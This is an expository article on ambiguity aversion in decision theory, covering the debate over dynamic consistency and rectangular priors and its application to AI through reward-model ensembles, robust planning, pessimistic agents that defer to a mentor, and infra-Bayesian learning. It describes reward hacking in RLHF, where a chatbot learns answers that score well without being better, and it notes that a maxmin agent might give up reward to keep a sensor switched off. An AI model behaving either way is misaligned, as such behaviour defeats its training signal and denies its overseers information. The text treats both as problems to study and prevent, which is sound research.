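Siniscalchi accepted in his reply, *Two out of three ain't bad*, that consequentialism and dynamic consistency together are equivalent to the sure-thing principle plus the usual way of updating. A theorist must therefore give up consequentialism, give up dynamic consistency, or restrict the attitudes to ambiguity that the model allows. Siniscalchi regarded the choice among these options as a matter of modelling taste, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein thought that each led to behaviour nobody could defend.

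### Dominated outcomes and refused information

Suppose the agent can have a free ticket on "red or yellow", or pay 0.1 for a contract. The contract pays 10 if the ball is yellow. If it is not, the agent learns this and then bets on red or black, and a winning bet also pays 10. An agent who does not foresee that they will switch to red buys the contract, planning to bet on black, because they value that plan at 20/3 − 0.1. Once they learn that the ball is not yellow, they bet on red. They have then paid 0.1 for the same bet as the free ticket, so they are worse off whatever colour comes up. The same happens at any price below 10/3. Siniscalchi agreed that such an agent is irrational, and defended only agents who foresee what they will do.

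An agent with foresight avoids this trap but will pay not to learn something. Suppose yellow pays 10 in any case, and the agent can choose between red and black either before or after hearing whether the ball is yellow. An agent who chooses early picks black and holds a bet on "black or yellow", worth 20/3. An agent who waits will pick red on hearing that the ball is not yellow, and so holds a bet on "red or yellow", worth 10/3. The agent will therefore give up almost 10/3 units to avoid free information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compared this to a statistician who declines to look at all the data. They found the behavior especially odd because economists introduced ambiguity to describe people who lack reliable information.

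Siniscalchi replied that the two options differ in more than information. Choosing early also lets the agent commit to black, so they are paying for commitment. A test of whether someone dislikes information itself would have to let them commit to a plan in both cases. This agent could then secure "black or yellow" with or without the announcement, and would be indifferent to hearing it. More generally, information cannot hurt an agent who can commit, since they can commit to ignoring it.

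A variant of the example separates the benefit of the information from the loss caused by switching. Without the announcement, the agent must choose between "red or yellow" and black alone, and the better of these is worth 10/3. With the announcement, the agent can take the 10 if the ball is yellow and choose between red and black if it is not. An agent who could commit to black would then have "black or yellow", so the information would be worth 10/3 to them. An agent who cannot commit will switch to red and end up with "red or yellow", which is only as good as having no information, because the loss from switching cancels the benefit.

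Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already considered the appeal to commitment. They argued that smokers who flush away their cigarettes are guarding against a craving they cannot reason away, and that a player who commits in a game may change what an opponent does. But the agent at the urn, in their view, has no opponent and is guarding only against their own way of interpreting evidence, which they are free to change. Siniscalchi saw no objective way to distinguish a craving for tobacco from a preference for red once yellow has been ruled out. He argued that if the agent has reflected and still has both preferences, a theorist should take them as given.

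Siniscalchi's analysis shows that refusing the information makes sense given the agent's preferences before and after the news. The critics' test is whether people would keep those preferences once they saw that holding both could leave them almost 10/3 units worse off. Siniscalchi assumed that people had already reflected on their preferences and kept them, while Al-Najjar and Weinstein thought it unlikely that anyone would. Neither paper reports an experiment in which someone explained the loss and then asked people to choose again. Siniscalchi ended by calling for more evidence on how people behave when they make decisions in stages.

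### Sticking to the plan

An agent could also resolve to carry out the original plan whatever the news. This restores dynamic consistency but gives up consequentialism. Suppose yellow pays 10 if the agent has paid a cost in advance, and nothing otherwise. The agent then hears whether the ball is yellow and, if it is not, bets on red or black. The table gives the maxmin value of each plan.

| Plan | Cost of 3 | Cost of 4 |
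|---|---|---|
| Do not pay, then bet on red | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Do not pay, then bet on black | 0 | 0 |
| Pay, then bet on red | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| Pay, then bet on black | 3.67 | 2.67 |

At a cost of 3, the agent pays and later bets on black. At any cost above 10/3, such as 4, the agent does not pay and later bets on red. Yet by the time of the bet, the agent has the same information in both cases, and a win is worth 10 more than a loss. The cases differ only in the money already spent. Economics teachers tell students to ignore such sunk costs, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein doubted that anyone could defend this behaviour as rational.

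Siniscalchi thought the talk of sunk costs was distracting. If the payment were zero, an agent who had "paid" it would still plan to bet on black, and one who had not would still plan to bet on red. The cost only determines which situation the agent reaches. The bet changes because of the 10 that yellow would have paid. The example therefore conflicts less with textbook economics, but the agent still chooses based on a payoff they know they will not get.

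Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff accepted this consequence and built updating rules around it. As Siniscalchi and the critics describe Hanany and Klibanoff's rule for maxmin, the agent discards the distributions that would make the agent abandon the plan and updates the rest. An agent who has paid 3 keeps only distributions that give black a chance of at least 1/6. After the news, the chance of black then runs from 1/3 to 2/3. Red and black are equally good, so the agent can bet on black as planned. An agent who did not pay keeps the whole set, and the chance of black after the news runs from 0 to 2/3.

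Al-Najjar and Weinstein objected that the same news should not produce different beliefs just because the agent had made a different plan. They also pointed out that the rule doesn't help the agent decide, since the agent has to find the best plan before updating. Siniscalchi answered that the approach is meant to make beliefs depend on the plan and that this is not inconsistent, but he shared some of their unease.

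His own example, restated for the common urn, adds the information that at most 30 balls are black. If yellow would have paid 10, betting on black is as good a plan as any. An agent who adopts it and hears that the ball is not yellow must discard every distribution except the one with 30 balls of each colour, and so gives red and black a chance of 1/2 each. If yellow would have paid nothing, the agent plans to bet on red, keeps every distribution, and gives black a chance anywhere from 0 to 1/2. Whether the agent still faces ambiguity after the same news therefore depends on what yellow would have paid. This is hard to reconcile with Ellsberg's definition of ambiguity, which depends on the quality of a person's information.

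### Rectangular sets of priors

In 2003, Epstein and Martin Schneider found a way for maxmin agents to keep both properties, by restricting the set of priors. Take two distributions *P* and *Q* from the set and combine them, using *P* for how likely each announcement is and *Q* for how likely each state is once the announcement has been made. For a state *s* in the announced event *E*, the combined distribution is

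*R*(*s*) = *P*(*E*) × *Q*(*s* given *E*).

The set is rectangular if every such combination already belongs to it. Prior-by-prior updating then never upsets the original plan.

The urn's set of distributions is not rectangular if the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow. Let *P* be the distribution with no black balls, which gives "not yellow" a chance of 1/3. Let *Q* be the distribution with no yellow balls, which gives red a chance of 1/3 given "not yellow". Combining *P*'s chance of "not yellow" with *Q*'s chance of red given "not yellow" gives red a chance of 1/9, but every distribution in the set gives it 1/3. If the agent were instead told whether the ball is red, the set would be rectangular and the agent would never want to switch.

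Adding the missing distributions would remove the behaviour that the model is meant to explain. The chance of red would then range from 1/9 to 1, although the agent knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red. "Black or yellow" would be worth 0 and "red or yellow" would be worth 10/3, so the agent would no longer make Ellsberg's choices.

If an economist knows in advance what people will learn and when, Epstein and Schneider's rectangularity condition makes it possible to solve a long problem by working backwards from the last decision. Al-Najjar and Weinstein replied that hearing that a ball is not yellow is nothing unusual, and that a theory of rational choice should tell the agent what to do next. Rectangularity does not provide an answer in that case.

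### Robustness instead of aversion

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agreed that the literature had not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational responses to ambiguity, but did not think that the problems with staged decisions proved them irrational. If ambiguity aversion is rational, those problems may be real difficulties that people have to live with. He objected more to the models' treatment of aversion as a taste, which does not explain why missing information should produce it. He started instead from incomplete preferences like Bewley's, which remain consistent under prior-by-prior updating. When the reasonable distributions disagree, he argued, a person should aim for a robust choice that gives due consideration to each of them and avoids arbitrariness.

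Nehring illustrated this with a version of Pascal's wager in which *m* rival gods each demand exclusive loyalty. If one of them exists, its followers get 9, followers of the others get −11, and a secular life gives −10. If none exists, any faith gives −1 and a secular life gives 0. Nothing favours one faith over another, so Nehring treated choosing a particular faith as no better than picking one at random, even though each may look attractive on its own because of its large reward. If some god exists, a random pick has an expected utility of −11 + 20/*m*. With more than 20 faiths, this is worse than −10, so a secular life is better whether or not a god exists.

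An agent who follows Nehring's approach may choose one option over another, then reverse that choice when the other options on the menu change. Many theorists would find this as hard to accept as a violation of the sure-thing principle.

### Caution learned from opponents

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also offered an explanation of Ellsberg's choices that leaves Savage's theory intact. Outside the laboratory, a person who offers a bet often knows more about the odds than the person who takes it, or can change them. It is sensible to distrust such a person, as a buyer might distrust the seller of a used car. People who carry this distrust into an experiment will avoid the unknown urn even though nobody there is playing against them. A maxmin agent likewise chooses as if an opponent filled the urn after seeing the bet.

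On this account, caution is wise when the other side may know more and a mistake when both sides are equally ignorant. A taste for known odds would produce the same caution in both cases. The critics cite Richard Zeckhauser, who thinks that typical investors are too bold in the first case and too cautious in the second. Halevy found that people who reduce compound lotteries correctly are mostly neutral towards ambiguity, and the critics infer that people who reason better are also better at telling when the habit of caution does not apply.

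Siniscalchi found it hard to believe that so many participants, in so many countries, were misapplying a rule of thumb, and noted that some experiments had tried to control for it. Kocher and colleagues later removed any reason to suspect a rigged bag, and a majority still preferred the known bag for gains at even odds. The critics could still be right, since a habit can operate without suspicion. But they have more trouble explaining why no such majority appeared with ten colours and a 10% chance of winning. An opponent who could rig a bag with two colours could rig one with ten, so learned caution should have led people to avoid both.

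Economists can defend models of ambiguity aversion as descriptions of behaviour whether or not the behaviour is rational, and some think the critics underrate how much the models explain. Al-Najjar and Weinstein replied that such models usually describe people who make Ellsberg's choices but solve complicated saving and investment problems without error. If the choices are a bias, they argued, economists need a reason to assume that the same people are rational about everything else.

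In *Rejoinder*, their answer to the replies, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) credited Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler with exposing important weaknesses in the foundations of economics. They agreed that the Bayesian method does not explain "what makes beliefs reasonable" or how people should form them. Gilboa and colleagues had made a similar complaint with the vaccine example. The two sides still disagreed about whether ambiguity aversion is a good response to this problem.

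Later work has shown that the smooth model can avoid this problem only in limited cases. In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) asked when an agent with a strictly concave φ can keep both dynamic consistency and consequentialism for one fixed announcement that leaves at least two states possible either way. This is possible if there is no ambiguity about the announcement, or none about what follows it. In every other case, φ must be exponential, which rules out the square root, and the agent must rank bets that depend only on what happens within an announced event in the same way however likely that event is. An economist who models people learning in stages therefore cannot, in general, fit φ to their behaviour and keep both properties.

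## Ambiguity-averse decision rules for AI systems

An AI system often has to act on several models that disagree, so its designers need a rule for combining them. The rules they have tried resemble subjective expected utility, maxmin and the smooth model. Suppose three learned models score two answers a chatbot might give. Answer A gets 9, 9 and 0, and answer B gets 5 from all three.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Choice |
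|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6 | 5 | A |
| Minimum | 0 | 5 | B |
| Smooth, square root | 4 | 5 | B |
| Smooth, φ(*x*) = −e^(−0.01*x*) | 5.91 | 5 | A |

The smooth rule favours B when it uses a square root, but A when it uses the exponential function in the last row, which is almost straight over this range. The match with the economists' rules is only an analogy, because in the urn problem a win has the same value under every distribution and only its probability varies, whereas these models rate the same answer differently.

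### Ensembles of reward models

Developers build models like these for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which one people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The scores are unreliable for answers unlike the ones people compared, so the chatbot may learn to give strange answers that score well but are no better, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

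One defence against inflated reward scores is to train several reward models, in the hope that they will disagree about strange answers. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) describes three ways to combine their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. A single faulty model can inflate the mean, but the minimum is not inflated as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer. However, if one model wrongly gives a good answer a low score, using the minimum can make the chatbot choose a worse one. If all the models overrate an answer, none of these rules will reveal the error.

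Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who shifts weight towards the lower scores but pays a penalty for moving away from the original weights. An answer with scores *r* is then worth

−(1/α) × log(average of e^(−α*r*)),

where a larger α means a smaller penalty. This is the certainty equivalent in the smooth model with an exponential φ, so it falls from the mean towards the minimum as α grows. Answer A is worth 5.04 when α is 0.1 and 4.07 when α is 0.2, so the choice switches to B at an α just above 0.1.

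The variance rule approximates this formula and matches it exactly if the scores follow a bell curve, but Answer A's scores do not. When α is 0.1, the variance rule gives A a value of 4.65, so it picks B. When α is 1, it gives A a value of −7.5, well below the lowest score any model gave. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because it is hard to estimate much about a distribution beyond its mean and variance from a handful of scores. Even the variance estimate is rough, with a typical error of about 71% for five models.

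In experiments, the cautious rules have mostly done better than the mean. Hahami and colleagues report that Coste's team found less reward hacking with these rules and that Eisenstein's team reached similar conclusions. Eisenstein's team also found that the minimum can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is too small or its members make similar errors. The minimum uses only the lowest score, so one bad model can determine the outcome.

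Researchers have since applied the same idea at other stages. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses a minimum over an ensemble while training the chatbot on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) leaves the chatbot unchanged, but has it write several answers and returns the one with the best score after subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. This second method works only if the penalty is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones.

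Caution early in training can also backfire later. Developers often first train a model on a fixed set of comparisons, with a setting that keeps it close to its original behaviour, and assume that a stricter setting makes later training safer. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) tested this with an ensemble of three small reward models and found that stricter early training could lead to more reward hacking later, when the model produced answers unlike those the reward models had learned from. This kind of caution favours familiar behaviour, so the result is not direct evidence against using the minimum.

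### Robust Markov decision processes

A robot makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. The usual model is a Markov decision process. In each state *s* the agent takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), and moves to a new state *s*′ with a probability that depends only on *s* and *a*. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published methods for agents that know these probabilities only approximately. Each state and action has a set *P*(*s*, *a*) of possible distributions over the next state, and the agent plans against the worst of them:

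V(*s*) = max over *a* of min over *p* in *P*(*s*, *a*) of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *p*(*s*′) × V(*s*′)].

The number γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. If the process has a last step, the agent works backwards from it.

The recursion takes a separate minimum for each state and action, which is correct only if the set of priors is rectangular. Suppose a delivery robot has to take two roads, exactly one of which is blocked. The blockage will delay the robot by 10 minutes whichever road it is on. The recursion uses the worst case for each road separately, which gives a total delay of 20 minutes, so the robot would choose a detour that adds 15. Because it plans one step at a time, the recursion in effect adds a distribution in which both roads can be blocked, which the original set of priors excludes.

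The sets can also account for details that an agent cannot model. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes how an agent can merge many detailed states into a few coarse ones, leave unspecified what happens within each, and still have guarantees about the detailed process.

In most research on learning in these processes, the agent trains in a simulation, and the true probabilities lie within some distance of the simulated ones. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, studied agents that learn from the real environment. They measured regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with what it could guarantee if it knew the true sets. With *S* states, *A* actions and *T* episodes of *H* steps each, their algorithm's regret grows no faster than *H*√(*S*³*AT*), apart from logarithmic factors. If the number of episodes rises a hundredfold,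 this bound rises tenfold, while the best earlier bound rises about 22-fold. However, the algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy left open whether an efficient one could do as well.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, objected that the 2005 methods require approximate knowledge of every transition, which an agent could get only by observing the failures it is supposed to avoid. Their agent starts with a prior over a countable set of world models, each of which may depend on the whole history, and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds β. It then follows the policy with the highest minimum expected reward over those models. A β of 0.95 makes the agent "95% pessimistic".

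Such an agent avoids anything new, so it needs another way to learn. It can let a mentor, such as a human, choose the next action. To decide when to defer, it samples one world model and one model of the mentor according to their current probabilities, and calculates the reward the mentor would get. It defers if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is 0.

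The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For an event *E*, the probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time, over its whole lifetime, is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(*c* × *w*).

Here *w* is the prior probability of the true world model, and *c* compares it with the prior probability of a second model. The second model is identical to the true one until *E* happens, after which it predicts that every reward is 0. No evidence from before *E* can distinguish the two, so if β is high enough, the agent keeps the second model in its set. Any action that causes *E* then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent will take another action or ask the mentor.

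The theorem assumes that the true world model is in the agent's set, that the set contains every model within certain limits on computing time and memory, and that a program within related limits can recognise *E*. It also assumes that real rewards stay above some positive minimum. The theorem is attractive for safety mainly because nobody has to describe *E* to the agent in advance. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, if the mentor's policy is among those the agent considers, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and the probability that it asks for help falls to 0.

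Suppose *w* is 1/100 and *c* is 1/10. For a 99% guarantee, β must be at least 0.99999, so the agent has to plan for some very improbable worlds. Designers who do not know the true world model cannot calculate *w*, so they know from the theorem that some β is high enough, but not which. Training under the mentor's control can help by raising the probability of the true model before the agent acts alone. The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, so the same caution discourages the agent from causing beneficial events that have not happened before. Once the mentor has caused *E*, the guarantee for *E* no longer applies. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is intractable except with very simple sets of models, and that their results about performance hold only in the long run.

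### Infra-Bayesianism

A real-world agent has to model an environment that includes itself and other agents at least as complex, so every model it can compute may be at least slightly wrong. Vanessa Kosoy and the pseudonymous Diffractor developed infra-Bayesianism for this situation in 2020. In their theory, a hypothesis can describe only part of the world, such as the claim that every other bit in a sequence is 0. The agent then maximises its worst-case reward over every possibility consistent with the hypothesis.

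Prior-by-prior updating would make such an agent dynamically inconsistent. Diffractor's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* gives an example in which an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments. In "copy", the agent gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In "reverse heads", it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says, but if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent does not randomise. Saying "tails" is clearly best when the coin lands tails, so the table compares only its options if the coin lands heads.

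| Method and choice if the coin lands heads | Copy | Reverse heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan before the toss: say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Plan before the toss: say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Prior-by-prior, after heads: say "tails" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prior-by-prior, after heads: say "heads" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Infra-Bayesian, after heads: say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Infra-Bayesian, after heads: say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

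Before the toss, the agent plans to say "tails" either way. After prior-by-prior updating, it no longer has a reason to, because both options have a worst case of 0. The infra-Bayesian update leaves the observed branch at its original probability of 1/2 and adds a constant for the expected reward from the ruled-out branch, which is 0.5 in "copy" and 0.25 in "reverse heads". The agent's totals are then the same as before the toss, so it ranks its options the same way. A final rescaling applies equally to both environments and does not change the ranking.

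The agent achieves dynamic consistency by giving up consequentialism, since its choice after heads depends on what it would have received after tails. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objection to such behaviour therefore applies here too. Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent update rule in 1993, and the newer work's main contribution is to combine it with theories of learning.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first small agent of this kind. In one test, the agent chose repeatedly between two arms, like the levers of slot machines, that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that they were in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian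 agent didn't assign one. The table shows the results for Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the highest expected reward.

| Chance that a world is risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

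The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to a regret of 39.6. The arms there differ by 0.4 per pull, so this is equivalent to pulling the worse arm 99 times.

That agent handles only a few simple hypotheses. Researchers have also studied how fast such an agent could learn in principle. In a robust bandit problem, each hypothesis gives every arm a set of possible outcome distributions, and an adversary picks one from the true hypothesis's set in each round. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) proved a regret bound for a family of such problems with a linear structure. The bound grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so average regret per round approaches 0. Appel and Kosoy improved the bound's dependence on the hypothesis space's dimension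 from quadratic to linear.

Neither result came with an efficient algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, gave one for a special case in which the arms and outcomes each form a ball, the rewards are linear, and each hypothesis restricts the average outcome by linear equations. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its regret again grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, the best possible rate. Several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them unless P = NP. Kosoy and Pathak connect this work to AI alignment, where they expect agents to face environments that none of the agents' models fully describes.

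### The case for a single prior

In *Knightian uncertainty* (2014), the alignment researcher Nate Soares rejected maxmin as a rule for ideal reasoners. His first objection was that it doesn't make an agent cautious. Suppose an agent must open drawer A or drawer B without knowing which of two boxes it faces.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (average $3) | Win $2 |
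| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (average $5) | Win $10 |

If utility is measured in dollars, the worst case for drawer A is an average of $3 and the worst case for drawer B is $2. A maxmin agent therefore opens drawer A and almost certainly loses $1,000. Soares argued that caution belongs in the utility function, where a large loss can count for more than an equally large gain. But a maxmin agent can also use such a utility function, and would then open drawer B. The example shows that maxmin is not a substitute for risk aversion, and Gilboa and Schmeidler never intended it to be one.

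His objection to permanent pessimism is harder to answer. A Bayesian agent becomes defensive when it learns that it has an opponent and acts on the probabilities when it learns that it doesn't, but a maxmin agent, Soares wrote, has to play defensively forever. Another experiment by Aryal and colleagues illustrates this. One arm paid with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and either probability could change at every step. Their agent always pulled the second arm, and would have continued even if the first had paid more for a long time. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because an adversary could be using the first arm as bait.

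The regret bounds partly answer this objection. A robust learner can discover which hypothesis is true. Appel and Kosoy point out that when several are true, low regret means earning at least roughly what the most favourable of them guarantees. So the agent can become less cautious with experience, but only if its hypotheses include a more favourable one that is true. Cohen and Hutter's agent also becomes less cautious, as its remaining models converge on the truth.

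Soares also objected that a maxmin agent's decisions depend on how it chooses its set of probabilities. Suppose a tennis match is already over, and the agent reasons that a given player's probability of having won must be either 0 or 1. If it includes both values in its set, it will refuse to bet on either player even at odds of a billion to one. If the set ran from 1% to 99%, it would accept any odds better than 99 to 1. Designers can use Cohen and Hutter's β to choose the set systematically, but they still have to choose β and the prior.

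A Bayesian agent depends on its prior too, as the median regret of 609.6 shows. But the prior in that test had to be very wrong to produce so much regret. The figures imply that each pull of the trapped arm lost about 9.6 in a risky world and gained 0.4 in a safe one. An agent that knew which arm gave rewards more often would therefore avoid the trapped arm if it gave risky worlds a probability above 4%. A designer who can roughly guess that probability has little need for maxmin on this problem. The case for maxmin is stronger when nobody can estimate even roughly how likely a disaster is, or when the agent's list of possible worlds leaves out the real one.

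Al-Najjar and Weinstein's point about refusing free information concerned people in economic models, but the theory implies that it also applies to some AI systems. A maxmin agent that updates prior by prior, and foresees that it will abandon its plan, might give up reward to keep a sensor switched off. Rectangular sets prevent this in robust Markov decision processes. The infra-Bayesian update prevents it by making the agent act as if it had committed to its plan, provided that nobody else reacts to what the agent learns. Siniscalchi's appeal to commitment is more convincing here than it was for people, because a programmer can make a system carry out its original plan. Cohen and Hutter's design doesn't ensure that the agent's set is rectangular, so their agent could still abandon its plan. They added the mentor because, as they say, pessimism discourages exploration.

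### How language models choose

Today's language models do not explicitly follow any of these rules, and their choices in Ellsberg's problems are not evidence of how an AI system should choose. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave small open models, including versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3, Ellsberg's two-urn choice, with 50 balls in each urn. Most of the models chose the urn with the known mix of colors almost every time. A review by Oechssler and Roomets, cited in *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017), found that the median share of people who avoid ambiguity was 59% across 39 studies.

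These choices may not reflect a stable attitude to ambiguity. Altering the models' internal activity to imitate sadness moved Qwen3-4B and a version of Olmo3-7B closer to ambiguity neutrality. The models' training data probably also included many descriptions of Ellsberg's urns and of what people usually choose. As with people, a model's preference for the urn with known proportions conflicts with Savage's axioms only if it holds whichever colour wins.
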